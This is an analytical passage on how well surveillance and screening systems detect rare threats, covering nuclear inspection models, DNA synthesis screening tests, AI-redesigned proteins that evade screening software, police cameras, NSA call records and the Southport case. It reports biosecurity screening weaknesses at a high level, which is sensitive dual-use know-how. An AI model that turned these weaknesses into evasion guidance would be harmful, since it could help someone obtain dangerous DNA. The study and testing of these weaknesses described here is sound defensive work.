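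An inspector can, to some extent, both deter violations and detect them by announcing how often visits take place and what the penalty is, while hiding the dates and methods. But outsiders may not believe a detection rate if they know nothing about how the inspector achieves it. When actors cannot be deterred, anything they learn from the announcements can help them escape.

Secrecy can also compensate for uneven coverage. If the smuggler does not know which port has the 20 per cent rate and picks one at random, his average chance of detection is 55 per cent, the same as under the even division. If he learns which port it is, his chance of detection drops back to 20 per cent. The even division is safer because it gives the same protection without depending on secrecy.

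### A race between hiding and finding

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a slower kind of adaptation, in which states that want a secret bomb and the inspectors who look for it both acquire better technology. Its Relative Advantage Index is P(t) − D(t), where P(t) is the ability to evade detection in year t and D(t) is the international community's ability to detect. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30, which favours the detectors.

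Concealment grows smoothly along an S-shaped (logistic) curve with a ceiling of 120:

P(t) = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth coefficient g is 0.23 in the Limited AI scenario, 0.33 in Disruptive AI and 1.19 in Transformative AI. Allison and Herzog associate these values with technology that doubles every 36, 25 and 7 months, respectively. Detection grows in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, because governments have tended to improve monitoring after a crisis. A crash investment programme, the "moonshot", would instead add 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6.

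A second logistic curve turns the index into the chance of detecting an attempt:

detection probability = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × index))

The 0.10 is a floor because even a very well-hidden programme may be discovered. Under the moonshot, 0.6 replaces 0.4, which makes the curve steeper. States begin secret weapons programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. In a variant with "opportunism", more states try when concealment has a large advantage, and the rate can rise to 0.20.

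The expected number of undetected attempts, R, is the rate of attempts times the chance of escaping detection, summed over ten years. The probability of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R), shown here in brackets.

| Scenario | Usual upgrades | Moonshot | Usual upgrades, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.17 (16%) | 0.003 (0.3%) | 0.17 (16%) | 0.003 (0.3%) |
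| Disruptive AI | 0.26 (23%) | 0.13 (12%) | 0.36 (30%) | 0.13 (12%) |
| Transformative AI | 0.40 (33%) | 0.39 (32%) | 1.44 (76%) | 0.90 (59%) |

Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain the risk if AI improves at a moderate pace. If AI improves very fast, they favour controls on the technology itself and efforts to reduce states' desire for nuclear weapons.

### Testing the model

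Allison and Herzog call the index a heuristic, not a prediction. Nobody has calibrated its points against real programmes, and the formulas make some of the results almost inevitable.

The detection curve is almost a step, with the chance of detection dropping from 90 to 20 per cent as the index moves from −5 to +5. Without opportunism, R is therefore roughly 0.045 (0.05 attempts a year times the 0.90 that escape) multiplied by the years left after concealment overtakes detection. Concealment overtakes detection in year 6.3 under Limited AI, 4.4 under Disruptive AI and 1.1 under Transformative AI, and using these years reproduces the first column of the table. Without opportunism, R could not exceed 0.45 even if concealment grew instantly.

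Concealment must also eventually overtake detection, because its ceiling is 120, while detection's is 59, or 82 with the moonshot. Under Limited AI, the moonshot delays this until about year 10.3, just after the calculation ends, which accounts for most of the moonshot's 98 per cent reduction in risk. Over 20 years, with no further upgrades and no opportunism, the reduction would be about 30 per cent.

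The starting point looks too favourable to the inspectors. Allison and Herzog say they chose the curve's slope to match the roughly 90 per cent chance of detection sought by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, when someone diverts a significant amount of material. But at an index of −30, only about one attempt in 180,000 escapes detection under their formula. Detection falls to 90 per cent only when the gap has narrowed to about five points. Allison and Herzog themselves say that inspectors largely missed Iraq's extensive secret programme before 1991.

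The rate of attempts has a little more support. The model assumes that each of about ten technically capable states has a 0.5 per cent chance a year of starting a secret programme, or about 0.05 programmes a year in total. As a check, Allison and Herzog count the programmes discovered since 1991, leaving out those that began earlier, and get 0.06 a year. But this count omits any programme that stayed hidden, and the model is meant to estimate those.

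One of their policy conclusions rests partly on the mistaken claim that raising the detection floor from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. In their formula, this change multiplies R by 0.85/0.90, a cut of less than 6 per cent. The floor might matter much more in reality, because the model gives each attempt a single chance of detection and real programmes last for years. With a 10 per cent chance of detection each year, 47 per cent of six-year programmes would be detected.

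### How fast states absorb new technology

Montgomery expects new technology to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. A state has to obtain the technology, put it to use, fit it into an existing programme and withstand other states' reactions, and it can fail at any of these stages. Designs and machines spread more easily than tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing the work and cannot fully write down.

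Montgomery's main example is the network of A. Q. Khan, who stole centrifuge plans from the European consortium Urenco and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that developed simpler designs themselves took an average of two. Because Khan's customers used the same parts, intelligence agencies also knew what to look for. The United States and Britain knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya, and they kept watching until they intercepted a cargo in 2003.

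Allison and Herzog reply that Khan's customers struggled with unfamiliar hardware, whereas general-purpose AI is a commercial product that many people already know how to use. They compare these users to Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists, who became the core of the country's military drone operations. An AI system might also supply some of the tacit knowledge that Khan's customers lacked.

This is a good answer to the claim that states will be slow to adopt AI. Montgomery's evidence on AI itself comes largely from work in 2020 and 2021, before today's language models. But the reply does not address the physical signs of a weapons programme. As Montgomery observes, a building full of 3D-printed centrifuges produces as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges. An AI adviser could suggest where to put the building but could not eliminate the heat.

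In the model's terms, Montgomery expects P to grow slowly. If g were below about 0.16, so that P took more than 4.3 years to double, concealment would not overtake detection within the decade and R would be about 0.01 or less. If P instead started at 40 and grew at the Limited AI rate, R would be about 0.38, almost the published figure for Transformative AI. Detection would still start ahead in both cases. An unmeasured starting value can matter as much as the difference between slow and explosive progress in AI. The inspection game also depends on unmeasured values. It gives an exact threshold for deterrence, but the inspector has to guess how much the other side values a bomb and fears being caught.

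## Covert tests and controlled trials of screening

An organisation that screens orders can measure its chance of detecting dangerous ones with a covert test. A tester with no harmful intent submits a known number of dangerous-looking orders without warning the staff, then counts how many get through. Ordinary records can't provide this measurement because they list the cases the organisation flagged but not the ones it missed. A supplier that raises no alarms all year may have had no dangerous customers, or it may have served every one of them.

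A covert test also covers more of the detection chain than a software test does. If the software flags an order and an employee ships it anyway, the company fails the covert test, even though its software would pass a test on its own. Researchers have run both kinds of test on companies that make DNA, one of the chokepoints that Bostrom wanted governments to watch.

### How DNA suppliers screen orders

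A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company that builds and ships the DNA. Before building it, the company compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that this comparison covers both the DNA and the protein it encodes, and that close matches get further review. The company also checks who the customer is and whether the stated research is plausible.

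An informal covert test helped bring about the screening of DNA orders. In 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* had a tiny piece of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that many suppliers at the time did not screen their orders, or did so only sometimes. Three years later, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agreed to screen every order, to have an expert review possible matches to a pathogen or toxin, and to keep records for eight years. Joining is voluntary, so these promises do not bind every supplier.

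Expert review has always been the expensive part of screening. As the price of DNA fell and the cost of experts did not, review took up a growing share of each sale. In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers proposed to drop expert review and rely on an automatic check against a fixed list. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough, and they withdrew the plan within months after criticism. In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) describe a free automatic system that they say has a negligible false-alarm rate and keeps customers' sequences private.

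### Orders placed with 38 suppliers

In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) tested how suppliers screen orders in practice. With the knowledge of law enforcement, they ordered DNA related to the poison ricin or the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. The named customer had no molecular biology publications and gave the address of a non-profit organisation with no laboratory. The researchers designed the orders so that any supplier following the US guidance of the time would have detected them.

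Of the 38 suppliers, 36 (95 per cent) shipped. Only one of the 36 asked for proof that the research was authorised. That supplier had noticed the ricin, but it shipped the influenza material without comment.

Law enforcement officials then told the researchers that they would speak to the suppliers. Several weeks later, the researchers sent an easier version of the test to eight American firms outside the consortium. All eight shipped the order, and none checked the customer's identity or reported the order. The researchers had no confirmation that officials had spoken to every firm, so the result may reflect a failure to deliver the warnings as much as a failure by the firms to act on them.

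These rates reflect both the software and the staff who respond to it. If *s* is the chance that a supplier's software flags such an order, and *r* is the chance that staff act on the flag, then the chance of catching the order is *s* × *r*. At most three of the 38 suppliers did anything visible (two did not ship and one asked a question), so *s* × *r* was no more than about 8 per cent. That could happen because staff almost never act on flags, even if the software is perfect, or because the software almost never flags anything, even if staff are diligent. Edison and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

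Several members of the consortium told the researchers that they had detected the sequences and shipped them because the law allowed it. US rules on dangerous pathogens did not cover what the researchers had ordered, and a supplier that held up a legal order to ask for authorisation could lose the customer to a less careful rival. Better software would not have stopped those firms from shipping the orders. Gammack, an industry executive, makes the same complaint in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, where he calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system" and asks for enforceable rules.

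The consortium called the study misleading. According to a summary by Epstein and colleagues, it replied that the companies knew the orders were connected to prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. If that is right, an unknown customer might have faced more questions. The reply is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of their customer, and outsiders cannot easily check which account is correct. The objection also applies less to the retest, which included no consortium members.

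The result is so lopsided that the small sample of 38 suppliers hardly matters. If they were a random sample, the share of all suppliers that would ship such an order is probably between 82 and 99 per cent. However, the sample left out Chinese suppliers, which may have 40 per cent of the world market. A test of this size also could not have shown that screening was reliable. Even if all 38 suppliers had caught the order, the true miss rate could still have been about 8 per cent, far above the 1 in 10,000 needed to be nearly sure of stopping 100 attempts.

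The testers were also experts who had studied the guidance, so the result may overstate how easily an amateur would succeed, although they deliberately held back from using their methods to the full. The gap between experts and amateurs may be narrowing too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that every AI agent tested on the ABC-Bench benchmark did better than the median human expert on tasks that included evading DNA screening.

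Having the DNA is still far from having a weapon. Producing an infectious virus from it takes further skill, and Edison and colleagues think the 1918 strain is unlikely to cause a pandemic today because related modern strains have left people with some immunity. Chan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 153 people in which mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks that modelled parts of the work. Newer models might help more. The shipment rate therefore measures how often one barrier fails, and the chance of an attack also depends on later barriers.

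### Proteins redesigned by AI

A second group of researchers tested the screening software on its own. The software checks for resemblance to known threats, but AI design tools can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while the protein may still do the same thing. For *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Microsoft worked with DNA suppliers and makers of screening software to find out how serious this problem was.

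Researchers generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and screening tools missed thousands of them, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The tools varied in performance, and the worst did very badly. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that Jacob Beal ran 10,000 altered versions of one toxin through one of the tools, which his team makes, and it caught almost none of them.

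The companies then wrote and installed a fix. Epstein and colleagues report that in a second attempt, the updated software flagged all but 3 per cent of the dangerous sequences. The software improved greatly in a short time because the people who found the flaw worked with the people who could repair it.

A 3 per cent miss rate is 300 times the 1 in 10,000 target mentioned above. But that target was for a pathogen that needs only one release, and a toxin does not spread from person to person. Edison and colleagues add that viruses tolerate much less rewriting than single proteins do, so redesign is less useful for hiding a pandemic virus. It is also unclear how many of the missed variants would have worked. The researchers judged this mostly from computer predictions of the proteins' shapes, because making and testing thousands of possible toxins would have been dangerous.

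In July 2026, members of the same team published a harder test of four of the repaired tools in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). The test used 5,505 proteins of concern, most of them redesigned, and 1,036 harmless ones. Two tools performed about as well as before without changes. A third missed too many dangerous sequences and a fourth raised too many false alarms, but upgraded versions of both did better.

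The researchers scored each tool with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high only if a tool produces few false positives and few false negatives. At the strictest level that earlier US policy had asked tools to reach by October 2026, the scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, so a supplier would want to know a tool's score before choosing it.

These scores are hard to apply to real orders for two reasons. First, the researchers kept only redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had flagged in the earlier study, because they wanted to see whether detection survived harder conditions. The test therefore provides little evidence about sequences that most of the tools had missed. Second, dangerous proteins outnumbered harmless ones in the test by about five to one. In real orders, harmless proteins vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a tool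 with a high score could raise mostly false alarms.

Wittmann and colleagues conclude that the repaired tools work against widely used design software. They cite laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that current software struggles to make a protein that evades detection and still functions. They also expect the protection to weaken. Detection fell towards zero as sequences became less similar to the originals, so the tools would fail against design software that could produce working proteins with almost no resemblance to the originals. Screening that predicts what a sequence does might solve this, but nobody has a version ready for use.

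The repair closed a weakness that the researchers had thought to look for. Its success is only weak evidence about the next weakness, which may come from a design method that does not yet exist. Regular testing by people with new ideas would help more than a high score on an old test.

### What the law requires

For most of its history, DNA screening in the United States was voluntary. The government issued guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. A framework published in 2024 would have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that declared they were screening, but President Trump rescinded it in May 2025, and his administration missed its own deadline for replacing it. The Department of Homeland Security had not produced the tests it was supposed to design for suppliers' screening when the order assigning that task lapsed in January 2025.

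The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, sets out the main terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and use software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. New benchtop machines must not run any job that such software has not authorised. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from further grants for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

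This addresses several of the failures in the covert test. A certified supplier can no longer keep a flag to itself, and its certified rivals have to ask the same questions. NIST will also test suppliers as an attacker would, instead of taking their word. If it sends them unannounced orders, it will learn how often their software raises flags and what their staff do about them.

But the obligation comes only with federal funding, so it would not cover the customer in the covert test unless the non-profit had a federal grant. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but NTI points out that nothing requires this, and a firm with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Still, a 2015 report that Epstein and colleagues cite found that federally funded researchers made up a very large share of American buyers, which gives suppliers a strong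 incentive to comply. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks that access to the American market could spread screening abroad in the same way. That would raise the share of sales that suppliers screen, but a plotter could still order from any supplier that does not screen.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026) reports that biosecurity researchers welcome the policy with reservations. Esvelt expects it to make misuse harder. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he worries that NIST has a lot to do in little time without an assured budget. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in use, but does not require it.

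Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the duty to private buyers. The first would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026.

As of June 2026, the European Union was still considering a stronger rule. Its proposed Biotech Act, introduced in December 2025, would legally require screening and customer checks regardless of who pays for the research. The United Kingdom's guidance, in place since October 2024, asks suppliers to verify every customer's identity, and asks both suppliers and customers to keep records of sensitive orders for at least three years. Like the early American documents, it is not legally binding.

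A little evidence suggests that legal duties change what suppliers do. Edison and colleagues report that suppliers serving French researchers used screening tools markedly more after a French rule on such orders became better known in 2024. The same suppliers had previously turned down free tools. The observation is promising but needs an independent check, because the paper gives no figures and Esvelt helped to develop one of those free tools.

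### Cameras and patrols in Newark

A report to the FBI prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it. Nobody can test this step in a trial on bioterrorists, but a trial in Newark, New Jersey, where police watch the streets through cameras, tested it on street crime.

CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that reviews crime programmes, concludes from two studies that the cameras alone had no significant effect on most measures of crime. Each operator had many screens to watch. Operators had to report what they saw through the ordinary dispatch system, which ranks incidents by urgency, so a patrol might arrive late.

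The trial tried to remove both obstacles. Researchers paired 38 camera sites by the number of calls to the police about violence, disorder and drugs. They randomly assigned sites either to carry on as before or to receive extra help. The help was an additional operator who watched only those cameras, and two patrol cars that responded only to what the operator saw. Violent crime and social disorder fell significantly at the sites that received help compared with the others. Drug crime changed much less.

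Both groups had cameras, so the cameras cannot explain the difference. The extra watching and the faster response together must have produced it. Every site that got the patrols also got the operator, so the trial raised *s* and *r* together, in the terms used for the DNA suppliers, and cannot show how much each contributed. A city that could afford only the operator or only the patrols could not tell from this trial which to choose.

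The result suggests that a weak surveillance system can become useful when somebody is free to respond, but it is less encouraging for the rare attacks that matter most here. Some of the fall in crime may have come from deterrence, as people noticed that a patrol car now turned up, and that would not stop an attacker who cannot be deterred. Thirty-eight sites were also enough to show an effect only because street crime is common. If each site averaged one serious incident a century, the researchers could have waited years without seeing a difference between the two groups.

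## What state monitoring of whole populations has achieved

To learn whether surveillance stops rare attacks, we have to look at systems that governments have run for years, because trials like Newark's can't measure this. Governments keep the records of most of these systems secret. One exception is a programme in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected telephone records on much of the American population.

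### Everybody's telephone records

Certain telephone companies gave the NSA nearly all their call records under a court order that the government renewed about every ninety days. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years in a database that trained analysts could search, according to a report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency in the executive branch.

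An analyst started from a "seed", the phone number of a suspected terrorist, and looked up its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those. If every number has 75 contacts that no other number in the chain shares, three steps reach about 420,000 numbers. *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014) reprints the Board's summary, which describes the aim as identifying communications among known and unknown terrorism suspects.

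After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, disclosed the agency's call-records programme in 2013, officials said NSA surveillance had helped disrupt 54 plots. That total included cases from a separate programme that collected the contents of foreigners' messages, so it did not show what the call records had added.

The Board, which could read the classified files, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the call records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Free Government Information quotes the Board as also finding that the programme had never directly contributed to discovering a previously unknown plot. In seven years, the records had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, but he was not planning an attack and the FBI might have found him anyway.

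The reason for this result was that the NSA's records mostly duplicated what the FBI could learn by other means. An investigator who has a suspect's number can get an order for that number's records from the telephone company, without a copy of everybody else's. Collecting everything in advance saves time and preserves old records, but the Board found no case in which either had been decisive. False alarms do not explain the result, because the NSA's analysts worked outwards from known suspects, which is the method Jonas and Harper recommend.

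The NSA also made little use of the database. Its analysts searched from about 300 seed numbers in 2012, while Britain's domestic security service, MI5, made 20,042 applications to search comparable British data in 2015. An agency that searched more often might have found more.

Board members Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissented. Brand argued that a preventive programme should not have to prove that it has already stopped an unknown attack, which is reasonable when attacks are rare. If the records were decisive in one case every 20 years on average, there would still be a 70 per cent chance of no such case in seven years. By the 3/n rule of thumb, seven years without a case rule out only a rate above about one every 28 months. The figure of 54 had suggested that the programme was routinely stopping plots. The finding is good evidence that it was not, but can't settle whether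 the programme was worth keeping as insurance.

### Starting from chosen targets

In July 2014, the Board took a much more favourable view of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. This legally contested power lets the NSA collect the contents of calls and emails, but only by targeting people it reasonably believes to be foreigners abroad. The Board counted about 30 cases in which this surveillance supplied the first clue to an unknown terrorist or plot. In 2009, for example, the NSA was monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote asking for urgent advice about explosives. The FBI traced the message to Najibullah Zazi and stopped his plot to bomb the New York subway.

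A stranger who writes to an al-Qaeda courier is far more likely to be a plotter than a random telephone customer, and investigators can learn what he wants from the message. Reading the courier's email was also faster than any alternative investigators had. But this kind of surveillance finds only people who contact a target.

The public can't check most of the 30 cases because their details are classified, and the agencies that supplied them wanted to keep the power. The Board's judgment here is more credible because it rejected similar claims about the telephone records, but it still doesn't establish how many of those plots would have failed or been discovered without Section 702.

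### The Southport killer's three referrals

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. His school had referred him three times to Prevent, a British programme that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists.

Counter-terrorism police first decide whether a referral needs further attention. If it does, they gather information, and a panel of local agencies called Channel may offer the person mentoring. The Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques* (2026) states that since 2015, police have triaged more than 66,000 referrals, panels have considered more than 12,850 cases, and over 5,700 people have agreed to take part. Roughly one referral in five therefore reaches a panel, and one in twelve leads to the person accepting help.

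The Southport Inquiry (2026) traces the warning signs back to 2019. That October, when the boy was 13, he told the helpline Childline that he wanted to kill another pupil. He admitted to police that he had taken a knife to school about ten times. The school expelled him. His next school caught him looking up American school shootings and made the first referral on 5 December. Six days later, he returned to his old school with a hockey stick and a knife and attacked a pupil.

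*Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025) reports that on 13 December a joint team from MI5 and counter-terrorism policing recommended referring the boy to Channel. A police intelligence unit then recorded no terrorism concern. The officer handling the case and a supervisor, who had the final say, kept it with the police instead of sending it to a panel. Two officers interviewed the boy in January 2020, and he expressed no extremist views. The police closed the case on 31 January, with no record of having received the results from his seized devices or the school's list of his searches. Merseyside Police did examine the devices, but the Inquiry found that they had used only very limited search terms.

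The second and third referrals came in 2021. One concerned social media posts that mentioned Colonel Gaddafi, and the other an internet search for London Bridge and a strong interest in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Neither was very alarming without the history. Both entries in the police database had the boy's surname misspelled, each in a different way, and on the second referral the supervisor could not find the first. The same officer assessed all three. The police closed each of the later cases within about two weeks of recording it.

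The police were asking whether the boy was being drawn into terrorism, and he had no clear ideology. Anderson thinks they should have sent the first case to Channel even under the rules of the time, because guidance from June 2019 had made clear that Channel could take people without a clear ideology. *The Prevent Counter-Terrorism Strategy After Southport* notes a similar judgment about the man who committed the 2021 Plymouth murders. Somebody had proposed him for Prevent, but officials decided he was not a terrorism risk because he lacked a clear ideological motive.

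The Southport Inquiry regards as its most important conclusion that no organisation took responsibility for the risk. The Prevent officers closed the first case partly because other agencies were already supporting the boy, while the local police's community safety team thought Prevent was now in the lead.

Another chance came in March 2022, when the boy went missing and police found him on a bus with a knife. He told them he had wanted to stab someone and had thought about using poison. The two probationary constables who dealt with him knew little of his history, and the police attributed the incident to his mental health. The Inquiry concludes that if the agencies had understood his record, the police would have arrested him and in all probability searched his home, where they would have found seeds for making ricin and an al-Qaeda training manual.

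Better software could easily have matched the records despite the misspelled name, and a language model could have summarized the knives, the assault and the three referrals together for the constables. But that summary would have gone to agencies that each believed somebody else was responsible.

Data collection also failed. No agency knew what he was reading at home or that he had bought machetes and the ingredients for ricin. His parents learned in the week before the attack that he was gathering weapons, but they told nobody. The Police Foundation's *The Southport Inquiry* highlights the Inquiry's finding that there were too few online "tripwires" to reveal a pattern of behaviour like his. More data might therefore have saved lives, especially if it had led the police to search the house.

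Anderson also examined the case of Ali Harbi Ali, who killed the MP Sir David Amess in 2021. Ali's school had referred him in 2014, and this time Channel accepted the case. The police commissioned seven mentoring sessions, but Ali attended only one and hid his beliefs. Nobody carried out the six-month review. Anderson cautions that the full course of mentoring might not have prevented a murder several years later.

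Inquiries that start from a killer and work backwards make the warning signs look clearer than they were, because they leave out the teenagers with similar records who never killed anyone. Suppose that 20 of the 66,000 people referred to Prevent would go on to kill, or one in 3,300. Even if the Southport boy's record made him a hundred times as likely to kill as the average person referred, his chance of killing someone would be only about 3 per cent. That risk would easily justify finishing the checks and offering him a mentor, but not locking him up for years. Prevent's successes are hard to count too, because nobody can tell which of the 5,700 people who accepted help would otherwise have attacked.

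Counter Terrorism Policing accepts that it contributed to the collective failure. The Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026) describes a stronger approach to repeat referrals, a taskforce on extreme violence not driven by ideology, and a bill that would make it a crime to plan a mass-casualty attack. The new offence would give police a reason to intervene against someone planning an attack without a political cause, though an agency would still have to notice the plans and take on the case.

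### Matching faces to a watchlist

Surveillance of crowds has a much better record when the police already know whom they want. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) points cameras at a street, and software compares each passing face with photographs on a watchlist. If a match scores above a set threshold, the software alerts nearby officers, who stop the person and check their identity.

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that live facial recognition led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the cameras scanned more than three million faces, with a false-alert rate of 0.0003 per cent. That comes to ten false alerts. If every arrest began with a correct alert, at least 99 per cent of alerts were correct.

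The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives more recent totals of more than 2,100 arrests altogether, and 12 false alerts from over three million faces in the previous year. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that police in Sussex scanned 180,000 faces and received 61 alerts, all of which they claim were correct. With so few alerts, the true share of wrong ones could still be as high as 5 per cent.

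These figures do not include wanted people who walked past without an alert. Britain's National Physical Laboratory measured such misses in 2023 by filming volunteers whose faces it had put on the watchlist. At a threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89 per cent of them. With a watchlist of 1,000 faces, it wrongly flagged about 1 in 60,000 other people, and with a watchlist of 10,000, about 1 in 6,000. At 0.64 it produced no false matches. At lower thresholds it wrongly flagged black people more often than others.

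Eight of the ten false alerts in London involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The Met says the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on how many of the people who walked past the cameras were black. Even if 40 per cent were, chance alone would produce eight or more in only about one of every 80 sets of ten alerts, assuming the alerts were independent. The small sample is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the imbalance.

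The false-alert rate, about 3 in a million, is below the 9 in a million that the imagined national search for plotters would have needed for 10 per cent precision. That doesn't show that similar software could find plotters. Face-recognition software is given photographs of the people it is looking for, developers can train it on millions of pairs of faces, and officers can find out within minutes whether a match is right. A search for future attackers would have no such photographs to work from, and a man wrongly suspected of a plot may have no quick way to prove his innocence.

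The Met also benefits from a relatively high base rate, since at least one passer-by in about 3,100 was someone it could arrest. If only one in a million had been on the watchlist, about one alert in five would have been correct, assuming the same false-alert rate and the laboratory's figure for sensitivity.

Finally, someone has already decided that the people on the watchlist deserve police attention. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that 549 of those arrested were wanted by the courts and 347 by the Met. The officers therefore usually had legal grounds for an arrest before the camera scanned anyone.

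Adding people to the watchlist who have only raised concern would remove most of these advantages. In the laboratory test, false alerts rose in proportion to the size of the watchlist. At the 0.6 threshold, a list of 66,000 people, equal to the number of referrals Prevent has received, would wrongly flag about one passer-by in 900, or 3,300 in three million. Correct alerts would not help much either, because the presence of someone once referred to Prevent is no reason to arrest them.

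### Cameras and crime

Arrest totals do not show how much crime the cameras prevented, since the police might have found many of the same people by other means. In Croydon, in south London, the Met ran facial recognition on fixed cameras from October 2025 to March 2026. The IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial* reports 170 arrests and a 10.5 per cent fall in crime compared with the same months a year earlier. The Met credits the technology for the fall, but crime might already have been falling, and without comparing Croydon to a similar town centre we can't tell how much the cameras contributed.

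Studies of ordinary cameras do have comparison areas. Piza, Welsh, Farrington and colleagues (2019), in *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention*, pooled 40 years of these studies and found that cameras reduced crime by about 13 per cent. Drug crime fell by about 20 per cent and vehicle and property crime by about 14 per cent each, but there was no significant effect on violent crime. Cameras worked best in car parks, and schemes in which someone actively watched the screens reduced crime more than those that only recorded.

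Deterrence could explain much of this. A car thief who notices a camera can look for another car or give up for the night, but people who lose their temper in the street do not usually check for cameras first. The pooled results are therefore fairly good evidence that cameras reduce planned theft, but weak evidence about attackers who cannot be deterred.

### A false gun alert near Baltimore

Newer software is supposed to detect danger as it happens. In October 2025, a student named Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside his high school near Baltimore while waiting for a ride home from football practice. According to the Institute of Current World Affairs (ICWA), surveillance software flagged him as appearing to hold a gun, and police arrived with weapons drawn and ordered him to the ground.

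Before police reached Allen, the school district's security staff had reviewed the image, seen no weapon and cancelled the alert. But the principal missed the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support.

We can't calculate the software's error rate from one incident without knowing how many hours of video it had searched, how many false alerts reviewers had cancelled without trouble, and how many real guns it had missed. The incident does show how dangerous a false alarm can be when it brings armed police, so a system that sends them needs a reliable way to call them off.

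### China's renewed camera network

China is upgrading its camera network, the largest in the world. According to a Financial Times report summarised by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, much of the present system is about ten years old, with worn equipment and software that does not work well together. It can reportedly record what happens but not recognise the intentions of people the police are not already watching.

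A series of sudden attacks in public places exposed that weakness. In November 2024, for example, a man drove into people exercising at a sports centre in Zhuhai and killed 35. Experts cited in the Financial Times report link such violence to a mental health crisis after the pandemic lockdowns and the economic slowdown. In 2024, the minister of public security ordered police to adopt AI-assisted "predictive control".

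The new cameras analyse video on their own chips, so no time is lost sending it to a data centre. They can flag dangerous driving, suspicious gatherings, break-ins, and people who have walked on a bridge for so long that they may be suicidal. Officers can also find footage by typing a description such as "woman in a red hat", where they once had to supply a photograph or watch hours of video. This should make it much faster to trace a suspect after an attack or follow somebody the police already want, but finding an unknown attacker beforehand is much harder.

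Some of the new software detects anomalies. ICWA explains that it learns what is normal at a location and flags what is rare there. It can't distinguish suspicious behaviour from behaviour that is only unusual. Someone who drifts towards the edge of a railway platform at noon may need help or may be looking for a dropped glove.

Suppose the cameras in a city of ten million people flag one resident in 100,000 each day. A large police force could probably handle the resulting 100 alerts a day. But if the city has one mass attack every five years, the police would answer about 180,000 alerts for each attack. They would catch the attacker only if he behaved strangely early enough, and a driver who turns into a crowd may do so only a few seconds before he hits someone.

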